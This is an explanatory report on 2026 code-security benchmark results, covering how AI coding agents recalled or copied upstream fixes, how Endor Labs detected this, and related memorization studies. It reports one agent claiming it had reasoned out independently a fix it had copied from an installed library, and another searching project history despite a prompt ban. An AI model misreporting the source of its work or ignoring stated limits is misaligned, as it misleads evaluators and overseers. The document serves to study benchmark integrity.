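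## June to August 2026: models that remember the fix

By the end of May 2026, Endor Labs had blocked or forbidden the main ways for an agent to look up a fix. It then tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which reached a SecPass of 23.5% in Claude Code and 24.7% in Cursor, the highest so far. Compagna went through the individual solutions and found that some matched the upstream fix even though the agent had looked nothing up. The model had evidently seen the fix during training and reproduced it.

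### The June audit

Endor Labs extended its checks to cover training recall and applied them to 17 combinations on the leaderboard. It confirmed 182 cases of what it calls cheating, meaning any use of an existing fix, and 137 of these (75%) were training recall. The counts for the individual combinations add up to 202, and Compagna does not explain the difference, but recall makes up at least two thirds of either total.

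Six cases were workspace leakage, in which the agent finds a fixed copy of the code elsewhere in its workspace. In a task from Mako, a library that fills in web-page templates, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 found an installed copy of the library and printed the fixed function. The agent wrote that this copy confirmed an implementation it had "reasoned out independently", but the transcript contains no earlier draft, and the solution matches the installed copy character for character. Leakage is visible in the transcript, but in a recall case the agent may open a single file and then write the fix, so most of the evidence has to come from the code itself.

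The re-evaluation changed the four newest results by very different amounts:

| Combination | First SecPass | Revised SecPass | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 23.5% | 14.5% | 28 |
| Cursor with Claude Opus 4.8 | 24.7% | 20.7% | 23 |
| Cursor with Composer 2.5 | 16.3% | 14.0% | 7 |
| Cursor with Gemini 3.5 Flash | 16.9% | 17.9% | 5 |

Endor Labs corrected its scoring at the same time, so recall does not explain the whole nine-point drop in the first row. The old method only counted failed tests. Each task has an allowance of expected failures, because some tests in a large project fail for reasons unrelated to the agent's code. The allowance was three for a task from Pillow, an image-processing library, so a solution that failed two tests counted as secure even though one of them was the task's only security test. Endor Labs now checks the results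 of the security tests themselves.

This correction can also raise a score. Gemini 3.5 Flash gained a point despite its five confirmed cases, and Codex with GPT-5.4 gained 4.5 points in the same re-evaluation.

The set of scored tasks seems to have changed too, since the first scores for these four combinations all correspond to whole numbers of solutions out of 166 tasks, and the revised scores to whole numbers out of 179. If so, Claude Code with Opus 4.8 went from 39 secure solutions to 26. A total of 39 out of 179 would have been 21.8%, so the different task set could account for up to 1.7 of the nine points lost. Compagna names the newly detected copying and recall as the main cause of the changes across the leaderboard. With 28 confirmed cases, that is probably true of Opus 4.8 in Claude Code as well, but the published figures are not enough to calculate each cause's exact share.

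### Evidence that a fix came from memory

Anthropic released Fable 5 in the week of the audit. In *Claude Fable 5*, Compagna (2026) reports 38 confirmed cases for the model in Claude Code, 33 of which were training recall.

The longest exact match came from NumPy, a library for numerical computing. After opening one file, the agent wrote 34 lines identical to the upstream fix, including a comment that an old behaviour "really should raise an error". Programmers who solve the same problem often write similar code because the language and the project limit their choices. But they can word comments however they like, since comments don't affect the program, so an identical comment is much better evidence of memory than an identical line of code.

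In python-rsa, an encryption library, the agent's code cited CVE-2020-13757, a number that appeared in neither the project nor the request and that nobody could work out from the code. The citation shows that the model remembered the vulnerability, but not necessarily the fix. It could have learned of the flaw from security advisories and still written its own repair.

The solution to a Jinja task copied the upstream fix's notes that a function's behaviour had changed in versions 3.1.3 and 3.1.4. Developers write such a note for the release that will contain the change, which is later than the version in the workspace. An agent could guess the next version number, so the notes alone are weaker evidence than a CVE number. But the solution also linked to the exact section of the HTML standard that Jinja's developers had cited, and an agent is unlikely to guess all of these details.

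*Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026) reports 28 more recall cases from a run of the same model in Cursor, and mentions a typo copied from an upstream fix. The typo is evidence of recall because reasoning about the code would not lead an agent to it.

A long match can make a model seem to have remembered more about security than it did, because most of a target patch restores an ordinary feature. In httplib2, a library for web requests, Fable 5 rebuilt a method of about 290 lines that was 97% similar to the original. That similarity could come from remembering the feature alone. The method's comments are better evidence that Fable 5 remembered the security fix, because they repeat the upstream fix's references to CWE-75 and CWE-93.

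According to Compagna's *OpenAI Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), the software flags a solution that is at least 90% similar to the whole upstream patch or contains at least 70% of its security-related part. A separate check for recall searches for copied comments and strings, CVE numbers, and remarks in the transcript suggesting that the agent remembered the fix. The language model then assesses each flagged solution based on how complicated the fix is and whether the agent could have derived the suspicious details from the project.

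### Recall-then-diverge

The similarity checks compared the upstream fix with the finished solution, so they could miss an agent that began with a remembered fix and then changed it. In *Best in Class, Novel in Method*, Compagna found this happening when Endor Labs tested Anthropic's Opus 5 in Claude Code later that summer, and called it "recall-then-diverge". The agent writes code or distinctive wording from the upstream fix in an early edit, then alters it in later edits until the result looks like independent work.

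One of the overly strict tasks exposed the problem. It comes from aiohttp, a library for web clients and servers, and its security test requires a very specific error message. The finished code did not show that the model had recalled the fix, so Endor Labs began to examine every edit the agent had made.

Compagna's measures for this examination include the overlap between the security fix and the agent's first edit, the highest overlap at any point in the session, and how suddenly the overlap appears. An agent working out a fix would normally approach it over several edits, with failed tests in between, while a remembered fix can appear all at once. If the first edit contains 80% of the security fix and the finished solution only 30%, a check of the finished solution with a 70% threshold finds nothing, but the edit history shows the early match.

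The remaining measure is the order of events. If a distinctive error message appears in the agent's code before the agent has read any file or test output containing it, the message must have come from somewhere else. This measure is the most convincing because it does not depend on a threshold. A high overlap in the first edit, by contrast, could also mean that the fix has only one natural form.

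The pattern does not show that a model was trying to hide anything. Agents revise code for ordinary reasons, such as a failing test, and each revision makes the code less like the original. A solution that has changed a lot may also contain real work. Fable 5.1, which replaced Opus 5 at the top of the leaderboard, had 17 confirmed cases, and 12 of them followed this pattern. Compagna says that in these cases the model recalled the structure of a fix but implemented it differently. Endor Labs gives no credit for such solutions.

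Endor Labs confirmed 38 cases for Opus 5, most of them training recall. It removed four secure solutions that had seemed unique to Opus 5, leaving nine other unique ones.

### Missed cases and false accusations

Checking every edit still cannot catch a model that remembers only the idea of a fix. In the html-sanitizer task, the whole fix is to convert unusual characters before removing tags. A model that had learned this from the upstream fix could write its own version from the first edit, and none of the text would match the upstream code.

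Fable 5's solution for jwcrypto, an encryption library, shows how hard such cases are to judge. An attacker could send a small compressed message that grew enormously when the library unpacked it. Fable 5 limited the compressed message to 256 KB, the same kind of limit the project's developers had introduced. The developers later had to limit the unpacked size as well, because a message under the first limit could still grow too large. Fable 5's code shared this weakness with the original fix, as it would if the model had remembered that fix. But limiting the input is also an obvious first idea, and the transcript shows the agent taking the size from a similar limit elsewhere in the project. Endor Labs kept the solution, along with a second near match from lxml, a library for processing web pages, but acknowledged that it could not rule out recall.

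Some verdicts changed later. Fable 5's count in Claude Code rose from 38 confirmed cases in June to 40 in September. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex had none in July, but Compagna lists one in September. The model's SecPass fell from 23.5% to 20.1% over the same period, a drop of six solutions out of 179, so the one newly confirmed case explains only a small part of it.

The opposite error is to reject honest work. In July the judge cleared all seven of GPT-5.6 Sol's flagged solutions. One was identical to the upstream fix, but it was only two lines long. The request was to set two named values, and the surrounding code determined how to set them. The agent had also reproduced the error before fixing it and written its own test for tampered data, steps it would not have needed if it were copying an answer.

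The Django password check was a harder case. It involves a fake check that hides whether an account has a usable password. GPT-5.6 Sol's solution contained five of the seven lines of the security fix. The judge cleared it mainly because there is essentially one way to write that logic and the comments differed from the upstream comments. The second reason looks weaker after the Opus 5 case, since a model can start from a remembered fix and reword it. The agent's earlier edits would be better evidence of whether it did so.

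Each verdict on a secure solution changes SecPass by about 0.56 points (1/179), so five or six wrong verdicts in the same direction would shift a score by about three points. That is as much as Compagna recommends allowing for luck.

Confirmed recall varies widely between models, even those from the same company. *Claude Sonnet 5 with Claude Code* (Compagna, 2026) reports only two cases of recall for that Anthropic model, along with six of workspace leakage. For GPT-6 Astra in Codex, the judge cleared all 16 flagged solutions. Codex confines the agent to its workspace and a set of approved commands, which helps prevent lookups but not recall. The low numbers for OpenAI's models must therefore reflect either less recall or recall that is harder to detect with these checks.

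### Memorization on SWE-bench

Researchers can also ask a model what it remembers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes such a test on a benchmark that, like SusVibes, takes its tasks from public Python projects. GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns, varying its approach. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. In one case, Gemini 3 Flash gave both after seeing only the task's identification number. GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them in its questions, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest examples for leaks. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

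Chen, Yang and colleagues' *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) measured how common this is. Experts showed each model a task description piece by piece and looked for correct details they had not yet revealed. Every model showed signs of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% it recalled parts of the fix or its tests. Fable 5's 33 recall cases on SusVibes are 16.5% of 200 tasks, close to the 18% figure. The comparison is rough because the models, tasks and methods differ, but it suggests that many tasks without confirmed recall may still have been partly familiar to the model.

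To test whether familiarity raises scores, Chen and colleagues changed how the projects looked without changing what the programs did. They reworded the task descriptions, renamed files and functions, changed the order of the code within files, and rewrote the code around each fault. Django's QuerySet, for example, might become LedgerSuite. Software translated the agent's commands back into the original names, so the original tests still worked.

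Success rates fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points across four models. GPT-5.4-mini's rate, for instance, fell from 46.8% to 35.6%. The researchers tested the model with the largest drop only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so that drop probably overstates the effect on the full benchmark. Renaming alone lowered the other three models' rates by 6.0 to 7.4 points, while rewording the descriptions lowered them by at most two.

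New names might make code harder to understand. Chen and colleagues therefore repeated the test with GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after the model's release, and it solved 17.3% of them (19 tasks) both with and without the changes. If the changes had lowered its score by the same proportion as on the older tasks, it would have solved about 14 with them. Chance could hide a difference of five tasks, so this result supports the memory explanation without proving it.

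The two models whose behaviour the researchers analysed in detail spent more than 80% of their extra steps finding and examining code. On one Django task, an agent needed 217 steps instead of 37 but arrived at the same fix. Familiarity with a project seems to help an agent find the relevant code as well as remember the answer. Endor Labs' checks would not detect the help with finding code.

### Is recall cheating?

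The argument for excluding recalled fixes is that the test is meant to measure reasoning about unfamiliar code. Most companies will use agents on their own private code, for which the model has never seen a fix. If a model scores well by recalling NumPy's own fix, the score overstates how well it will do on that code. Comparisons between models would also partly measure which had memorized more of the 200 fixes.

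Remembering a fix is useful in ordinary work, and Compagna grants that there is nothing inherently wrong with it, since human programmers also reuse what they have seen. A developer working on python-rsa would want an agent that remembered the library's past vulnerabilities. The benefit is limited when a fix has been published, because the developer can usually install the corrected version. But knowing about old flaws also helps programmers avoid similar ones in new code, and there is no clear line between that kind of learning and remembering a particular fix.

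"Cheating" is a poor word for recall because it suggests that the model broke a rule it could have followed. Fable 5 did break such a rule once, when it searched a project's history even though the prompt explicitly banned it. But a model has no comparable way to set aside what it learned in training. Endor Labs has published conflicting views on whether instructions could help. The audit suggests adding clearer guidance about memorization to the prompt, while the Fable 5 post, published the same day, states that no prompt instruction can prevent recall.

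A model may also be unable to tell memory from reasoning. OpenAI found an example in GPT-5.2's written reasoning on a Django task whose tests required a setting that the description did not mention. While planning its solution, the model wrote that the setting was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" and decided to implement it. It seems to have partly recognised this as a memory but treated it as another fact about the problem. A rule that solutions must come from the agent's own reasoning is hard to apply here.

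Counting recalled solutions as failures can also understate a model's ability, as it did with copied ones. Opus 5's SecPass is 46.4% with recall kept and 32.4% with it removed, or 83 and 58 of the 179 tasks. Judging by its FuncPass scores, Endor Labs removed 33 working solutions. Leaving out those 33 tasks would give 58 secure solutions out of 146, about 40%. This estimate can also be biased, since the tasks a model remembers may be easier or harder than the rest. But leaving them out is more accurate than counting them as failures, because a recalled solution is not evidence of how well or badly the model reasons. Endor Labs now publishes both sets of scores, so readers can do this calculation themselves.

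### Rewritten, newer and private tasks

Endor Labs and the SusVibes researchers are exploring ways to disguise the projects by renaming parts of the code, rearranging modules and changing comments. The SWE-bench experiment suggests that this would make a model's memory less helpful. It could also leave the security problem intact. In the Home Assistant task, an agent would still have to discover that static routes skip the login check, whatever they were called. The disguise would be imperfect because names from outside libraries have to stay the same for the program to run, and a model might recognise a well-known project from what it does.

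Tasks based on fixes published after a model's training would avoid the problem more directly, but they are scarce. SusVibes yielded about one task for every hundred security fixes, so 50 new tasks would require about 5,000 new fixes. Chen and colleagues note that benchmarks built from recent tasks are limited in size and in the types of problem they cover. The tasks would also need continual replacement as new models train on more recent data.

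OpenAI recommends password-protecting benchmark files and having developers filter out files with canary strings, unique pieces of text that mark a document as test material. Neither measure would do much to protect SusVibes, because the fixes are in the public projects themselves. Tasks written privately by experts would be safer but cost more to produce.

Switching to another public benchmark can bring different problems. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found less memorization. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later withdrew that recommendation after an audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated review with human supervision judged 27.4% of the tasks broken, and software engineers judged 34.1% broken in a separate review. Common faults included tests that required details missing from the task description, much like the overly strict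 tasks in SusVibes. OpenAI now calls for benchmarks that experienced developers build specifically for testing models. If those tasks also stayed private, outsiders would have a harder time detecting such faults, and a company like Endor Labs could not repeat a university's study with the university's own tasks.

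## June to September 2026: from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1

In June 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 19.0% SecPass in Claude Code. By September, Fable 5.1 had scored 37.4% in the same harness and taken first place on the leaderboard. Both figures count recalled solutions as failures. Roughly half of the improvement came from Fable 5.1 producing working code more often, and the other half came from more of its working code being secure.

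### Fable 5 in Claude Code and in Cursor

Compagna tested Fable 5 in Claude Code within days of its release. The agent produced working code on 107 of the 179 scored tasks (a FuncPass of 59.8%), and 34 of those solutions were secure. The FuncPass was modest for a heavily promoted model, since Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 73.7% in the same harness.

Fifteen attempts ran past the 40-minute limit, more than for any earlier combination. Four of them still produced working code, and two of these were also secure. If the other 11 had all worked given more time, FuncPass would have risen by about six points. Removing recalled and copied solutions had a larger effect, 16.8 points by Compagna's September figures.

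A week later, Cursor with the same model produced 130 working solutions (72.6%), of which 52 were secure. Its SecPass of 29% was the highest so far. Compagna wrote that roughly seven in ten working solutions still left the vulnerability open, but the correct figure is six in ten, because 78 of the 130 failed the security tests. Seven in ten is the share of all scored tasks without a secure solution, including those where the code did not work.

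Fable 5's secure share was 40% in Cursor and 32% in Claude Code. Cursor produced secure code on 25 tasks where Claude Code did not. On 13 of these, Claude Code's solution worked but failed the security tests, so the two differed only on security. On three other tasks, Claude Code's solution was secure while Cursor's worked but failed the security tests. If the harnesses were equally good at security, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 13 to 3 only about 2% of the time.

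### Path traversal in LangChain

Compagna examined the 13 tasks and found that Claude Code had usually understood the type of vulnerability, but that Cursor's solution was more complete. One example is CVE-2024-3571, a flaw in LangChain, a library for building applications on language models. Part of LangChain stores items as files inside a chosen directory and turns the key a program uses to request an item into a file path. In a path traversal attack (CWE-22), someone supplies a key that leads out of the directory, for instance to the computer's list of user accounts. The secure version works out the full path for every key and refuses any path outside the directory.

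Both agents wrote this check and applied it to reading, writing and deleting. Another function in the store lists all keys that begin with a given prefix, which also comes from the user. The agent in Cursor applied the same check to the prefix, but the agent in Claude Code used the prefix only to filter the list, so this function gave access to the store without the check.

Claude Code's agent had included the check in its first draft. The harness rejected that draft because the agent had not yet read the file it was about to overwrite, and the agent left the check out when it wrote the file again. Compagna treats this as a difference between the harnesses, but it could also be an accident that a second run would not repeat.

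Judging by the code Compagna shows, the omission did not expose any files. The function searched only among files inside the directory, so if given a prefix such as "/etc/passwd", it found no matches and returned an empty list, whereas the secure version would raise an error. This makes the case a better example of an incomplete defence than of a usable vulnerability.

A similar omission had worse consequences in Aodh, the alarm service of the OpenStack cloud software. Aodh stores trust IDs, which work much like credentials. Both agents fixed the core of CVE-2017-12440 by stopping clients from supplying their own trust IDs. But Claude Code's version returned the stored IDs to clients, whereas Cursor's removed them from every response.

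Cursor's advantage may come partly from memorization. In a task from Wagtail, a system for managing websites, the agent had to stop browsers from treating a form's help text as markup. Cursor's agent did this, unlike Claude Code. But during the session, it searched the project for a setting called HELP_TEXT_ALLOW_HTML, which did not exist until Wagtail's developers introduced it in the upstream fix.

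Endor Labs later extended its recall checks to the agent's earlier edits. The SecPass of Cursor with Fable 5 then fell to 25.7%, according to a summary of Compagna's post on Opus 5. Claude Code with Fable 5 scored 19.6% in September, so the gap between the harnesses had shrunk from ten points to about six, which is still more than the three or four points that chance could easily explain.

Another reason for caution is that each harness had only one run. Cursor also served a mix of Fable 5 variants, with and without "thinking" (extended reasoning before an answer), probably because the company was still adjusting its set-up for the new model. Anthropic's safeguards could also have passed some requests to the older Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from deeplearning.ai, reports that the safeguards kept several independent testers from fully evaluating Fable 5. Compagna saw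 no switch to Opus 4.8 in the Cursor run but had not checked thoroughly enough to rule it out. A switch to a weaker model would be unlikely to explain a higher score.

### Other models in two harnesses

Cursor's advantage on security does not carry over to every model. When GPT-5.5 came out in April, *GPT-5.5 Sets a New Code Security Record with Cursor, not Codex* (Plate, 2026) reported that the model set the record in Cursor and tied for third on security in Codex. By the scores in Endor Labs' June listing, though, GPT-5.5 produced more working solutions in Cursor, but 28% of them were secure, compared with 36% in Codex.

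Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper Anthropic model, did better on both scores in Claude Code than in Cursor. *Sonnet 5 vs Fable 5* (Compagna, 2026) lists 83.2% FuncPass and 19.6% SecPass in Claude Code, against 63.1% and 15.6% in Cursor. Timeouts were the main cause. In the first round, 65 of the 200 attempts in Cursor timed out, compared with 20 in Claude Code.

To remove this effect, Compagna compared the two models only on tasks where neither had timed out, and left out confirmed copying and recall:

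| Harness | Tasks kept | Sonnet 5: FuncPass / SecPass | Fable 5: FuncPass / SecPass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 127 | 93.0% / 23.0% | 93.7% / 42.1% |
| Claude Code | 175 | 91.3% / 22.0% | 80.8% / 25.6% |

The rows cover different tasks, so comparisons between them are approximate. Still, Sonnet 5 did about equally well in both harnesses once it had time to finish, while Fable 5 did much better in Cursor. Timeouts cannot explain Fable 5's better results in Cursor, because it timed out more often there (37 times in the first round) than in Claude Code (15).

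Fable 5's code was also more secure than Sonnet 5's in both harnesses, although Fable 5 made only about 35 tool calls per task, compared with about 55 for Sonnet 5, mostly because it read and searched less. Compagna suspects that Fable 5 relies more on patterns it already knows, which would also fit its higher rate of recall.

In *Claude Sonnet 5 with Cursor*, Compagna (2026) calls this the first time Claude Code had beaten Cursor with the same model, but the June listing already contained another case. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 44.1% FuncPass and 9.5% SecPass in Claude Code, compared with 27.9% and 5.6% in Cursor.

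### Opus 5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra

Three further combinations passed 30% SecPass by early September. The table shows them with the June results for Fable 5.

| Combination | FuncPass | SecPass | Secure / working solutions | Secure share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5 | 59.8% | 19.0% | 34 / 107 | 31.8% |
| Cursor with Fable 5 | 72.6% | 29.0% | 52 / 130 | 40.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 58 / 132 | 43.9% |
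| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 61 / 147 | 41.5% |
| Claude Code with Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 67 / 156 | 42.9% |

Fable 5.1 had nine more secure solutions than Opus 5 because it had more working solutions, although a slightly smaller share of them were secure. The lead also depends on the rule about recall. If recalled solutions were kept, Opus 5 would be ahead on SecPass, 46.4% to 41.3%.

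Fable 5.1 finished every task without a timeout and averaged 42 tool calls per task, compared with 75 for Opus 5. Compagna notes that Fable 5.1 ran on a newer version of Claude Code than Opus 5 and Fable 5 had. Some of the improvement could come from the newer harness, and the effect could be large, given how differently Fable 5 performed in Cursor.

GPT-6 Astra scored about 14 points higher on both measures than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model in Codex, and Endor Labs removed none of Astra's solutions. Astra was slow, and 29 of its attempts reached the one-hour limit. Codex submits whatever code exists when time runs out, so 22 of those attempts still passed the functional tests, and 12 also passed the security tests. Fable 5 had a 40-minute limit in its June run, so the comparison slightly favors Astra. The longer limit made little difference to Fable 5.1, which took more than 40 minutes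 on one task.

Compagna's report on Astra, published four days after the one on Fable 5.1, lists Fable 5.1 at 36.9% SecPass instead of 37.4%. The difference is one solution, 66 instead of 67, which the report does not explain. Endor Labs used the lower figure in November, so it compared Fable 5.2 with a baseline of 66 secure solutions. With the lower figure, Fable 5.1's secure share falls to 42.3%.

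### Is 42% a property of the problem?

Haynes noticed that Fable 5.1 and Astra had almost the same secure share, although they came from different companies and ran in different harnesses. Haynes took this as a sign that the difficulty lies in the task rather than in any particular model.

The match is weaker evidence than it seems. The shares in Haynes's comparison differ by 1.4 points, or two solutions. Astra would have matched Fable 5.1's share with 63 secure solutions instead of 61. Luck alone typically changes a combination's total by about two solutions from one run to the next, so two models that really differ by several points could easily get shares this close in a single run.

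Earlier results do not cluster around 42% either. In the June listing, the secure share ranged from 12% for Claude Code with Opus 4.5 to 36% for Codex with GPT-5.5. Sonnet 5 is evidence against a common limit that models approach as they get better at producing working code. In Claude Code it had a slightly higher FuncPass than Astra, but by Compagna's figures only about 24% of its working solutions were secure. The 42% figure was not a ceiling, since Fable 5.2 reached 57% in November.

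Haynes also describes a jump from roughly 30% to roughly 42% in one generation. OpenAI's models in Codex improved less steadily. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had secure shares of about 35% and 36%, and GPT-5.6 Sol fell to 30% before Astra reached 41.5%, about six points above GPT-5.5.

All these models face the same security tests, some of which are probably too strict, and training may do little to discourage hidden flaws in any of them. This can explain why every model has a gap between function and security, but not how large the gap should be.

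### The Vyper array bug

Haynes makes a stronger case that ordinary tests are poor at finding these flaws, with an example from Vyper, a language for blockchain programs. The flaw, CVE-2023-31146, was in the compiler, which translates Vyper programs into instructions the blockchain executes.

A variable-length Vyper array is stored as its length followed by its elements. When a program accesses an element, the compiled code checks the requested position against the stored length and stops the program if the position is out of range.

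Suppose that an array has one element, and the program replaces the array with a list of its own first three elements:

a = [a[0], a[1], a[2]]

Positions start at zero, so a[1] and a[2] do not exist and the program should stop. But the vulnerable compiler stored the new length, three, before it copied the elements. The check then compared positions 1 and 2 with a length of three and passed, so the program read memory beyond the end of the array. The upstream fix copies the elements first, then stores the length.

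If the array really has three elements, both orders give the same result. A tester would notice the flaw only by putting the same array on both sides of an assignment and asking for elements that do not exist. Haynes points out that every functional test in the project would still pass if someone swapped the lines back.

At the time, Claude Code with Fable 5.1 was the only combination to solve this task securely. The agent spent about 90 turns reading the compiler before it wrote anything, then rebuilt four functions. Its version copies the elements one at a time and stores the length last. This version passed all eight cases of the security test.

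Fable 5.1's working solutions were insecure 57% of the time, so Haynes compares trusting code that passes the tests to flipping a coin. The comparison is fair for SusVibes, but working code should be secure more often on ordinary features, where security traps are less common.

### Training a model to plan and test for security

In *SecureVibe* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon, including two of the creators of SusVibes, tried to raise the secure share through training. They first compared GPT-5.6 Sol with Qwen 3.5 35B, a small open model, in the same harness. On tasks where both produced working code, Qwen was less than half as likely as Sol to plan for the hidden security risk and test for it.

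They then looked at 166 working solutions by GPT-5.6 Sol. Passing the security tests correlated with protective code (0.47), planning (0.29) and testing (0.20) aimed at the actual vulnerability. Security testing of any kind had a slightly negative correlation (−0.19), perhaps because agents do more of it on difficult tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol itself labelled the transcripts, so its blind spots may have affected these numbers.

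Wang and colleagues trained Qwen on four kinds of examples: writing ordinary features, writing features when the request named the vulnerability, predicting which weaknesses a feature might have, and writing security tests. They then used one of two further methods. One was reinforcement learning, in which the model received a reward of 1 for secure, working code, 0.5 for working but insecure code, and a penalty for broken code.

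In the other method, the model attempted a task without hints, then a copy of it, acting as a teacher, was given the attempt along with detailed hints about the vulnerability. Training moved the model's prediction for each next piece of text closer to the teacher's, so the model learned to behave more as if it had the hints. This works even when the model almost never writes a secure solution and so would learn little from rewards.

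The paper's abstract reports an 11.5-point improvement on SusVibes. This is the hint-trained Qwen model's gain in SecPass on the 78 of the benchmark's 186 tasks whose weakness types did not appear in the training data. SecPass on these tasks rose from 7.7% to 19.2%, or from six tasks to 15. The abstract also mentions 13.6 points on SusVibes, but that figure is for FuncPass.

More than half of the security gain came from better coding in general. On the 78 tasks, the number of working solutions rose from 16 to 30, and the share of these that were secure rose from 38% to 50%. This increased the number of secure solutions from 6 to 15. If the share had stayed at 38%, about 11 of the 30 would have been secure, so the higher share accounts for roughly four of the nine additional secure solutions.

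Wang and colleagues measure the gap differently, as FuncPass minus SecPass, and report that their trained models have a smaller gap on SusVibes than GPT-5.6 Sol. A model can have a small gap by this measure only because little of its code works. On the 78 tasks, the gap widened from 12.8 to 19.2 points, even though a larger fraction of the working code was secure.

Results on other benchmarks were uneven. The hint method raised SecPass from 18.5% to 32.9% on web backends built from scratch. On PatchEval-Gen, which uses the SusVibes approach on projects in three programming languages, it raised SecPass only from 13.3% to 15.3%, not much more than the variation between runs. Training only on secure solutions lowered that score to 9.3%, apparently because the examples taught the model to write similar features but not what made them secure.

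Hints that named the type of weakness barely helped, as in the earlier SusVibes experiments, while hints with specific malicious inputs helped considerably more. The hard part seems to be turning a known type of weakness into an attack on the code at hand. Claude Code's agent had the same difficulty with LangChain, where it knew about path traversal but did not apply the check to the prefix.

These results suggest that developers can train models to write more secure code, and that some of the improvement extends to unfamiliar types of weakness. They do not show how large the improvement can get. The trained model still failed to produce secure code on about four in five of the 78 tasks, and a method that helps a small model may help a model like Fable 5.1 less, because Fable 5.1 already plans and tests for security on its own.

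## November 2026: Fable 5.2's scores and the 63 removed solutions

The title of Endor Labs' November post describes the run with Fable 5.2 as "cheaper and faster, not more secure, and much more memorization". The agent's SecPass of 36.9% tied with Fable 5.1's for first place on the leaderboard, but its FuncPass was 64.8%, compared with 87.2% for Fable 5.1.

Both scores are percentages of 179 tasks. In counts, Fable 5.2 has 116 working solutions, 40 fewer than Fable 5.1's 156. For each model, 66 of the working solutions are secure.

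The drop of 40 is more likely to come from the removed solutions than from Fable 5.2 being much worse at writing working code, because each removed solution counts as a failure on both scores. Endor Labs removed 63 solutions for Fable 5.2 and had confirmed only 17 cases for Fable 5.1. Some of the 46 extra cases may fall on the 21 overly strict tasks, which don't count towards the scores, but the rest can still explain most or all of the drop.

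The exact tie on security depends on a single task. Endor Labs first credited Fable 5.1 with 67 secure solutions and lowered this to 66 within days. One working solution must have lost its credit for security alone, because Compagna still listed 17 confirmed recall cases and a FuncPass of 87.2% alongside the lower figure. Another recall verdict would have added a confirmed case and lowered FuncPass.

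GPT-5.6 Sol had a larger correction, losing six solutions on each score between Compagna's July post and the September figures. Fable 5.2's result could change by a similar amount.

### Scores with recall kept and removed

The table shows the scores with recall kept and removed that Compagna published in September for three earlier models in Claude Code:

| Model | Confirmed cases | FuncPass, recall kept | FuncPass, recall removed | SecPass, recall kept | SecPass, recall removed |
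|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 40 | 77.1% | 60.3% | 31.8% | 19.6% |
| Opus 5 | 38 | 92.2% | 73.7% | 46.4% | 32.4% |
| Fable 5.1 | 17 | 93.9% | 87.2% | 41.3% | 37.4% |

Fable 5.2's scores of 64.8% and 36.9% exclude recalled solutions, so its FuncPass can be compared with the 87.2% in the last row, but not with the 93.9%.

Converted into counts, the table shows that the rule removed 30 working solutions from Fable 5, 33 from Opus 5 and 12 from Fable 5.1. Of these 75 solutions, 54 (72%) had passed the security tests, compared with 40% of the working solutions that the three models kept. A higher rate is expected because the upstream fix is secure by definition, so a model that reproduces it also produces a secure solution. The rate is probably below 100% because a model may remember most of a function but not the few lines that fixed the vulnerability.

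The same counts give a rough estimate of Fable 5.2's score with recall kept. For the earlier models, between 71% and 87% of the confirmed cases were working solutions on scored tasks. The rest were for the 21 unscored tasks or did not work. If Fable 5.2's 63 removed solutions followed the same pattern, 44 to 55 of them were working solutions on scored tasks, and its FuncPass with recall kept would be between 89% and 96%. This estimate relies on only three earlier runs, but it is close to the results for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 and gives no reason to think Fable 5.2 is worse at writing working code.

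Fable 5.2 would probably also lead on security if recalled solutions counted as passes. Opus 5 has the highest score in the table on that basis, with 83 secure solutions. Fable 5.2 would need 18 of its 63 removed solutions (29%) to have passed the security tests on scored tasks. In the earlier runs, 57% of all confirmed cases had done so.

### Recalled tasks left out of the calculation

SecPass counts each removed solution as a failure, so the score is a minimum. Unless the checks missed some recall, Fable 5.2 solved at least 66 of the 179 tasks securely without remembering the answer, and it might have solved some of the others if it had not remembered their answers. The minimum is fairly informative for a model with little recall but much less so for Fable 5.2, because Endor Labs removed nearly a third of its 200 solutions.

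The alternative is to leave recalled tasks out of both parts of the fraction. If S is the number of secure solutions that count, N the number of scored tasks and R the number of scored tasks with confirmed recall, the two calculations are:

SecPass as Endor Labs publishes it = S / N

SecPass with recalled tasks left out = S / (N − R)

For Fable 5.2, R depends on how many of the 63 removed solutions belong to the 21 unscored tasks. R is 63 if none do, leaving 116 tasks, and 42 if the model recalled the fix on all 21, leaving 137. The earlier models have smaller ranges because the number of working solutions they lost can be calculated from their scores with recall kept. GPT-6 Astra in Codex has no range because Endor Labs removed none of its solutions.

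| Combination | Secure solutions | Tasks left | SecPass as published | SecPass with recalled tasks left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5 | 35 | 139–149 | 19.6% | 23–25% |
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 179 | 34.1% | 34% |
| Claude Code with Opus 5 | 58 | 141–146 | 32.4% | 40–41% |
| Claude Code with Fable 5.1 | 66 | 162–167 | 36.9% | 40–41% |
| Claude Code with Fable 5.2 | 66 | 116–137 | 36.9% | 48–57% |

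The last column is recalculated from Endor Labs' figures and does not appear on the leaderboard. The recalculation changes the ranking in two places. Opus 5 moves ahead of GPT-6 Astra and ties with Fable 5.1, and Fable 5.2 moves from a tie to a clear lead.

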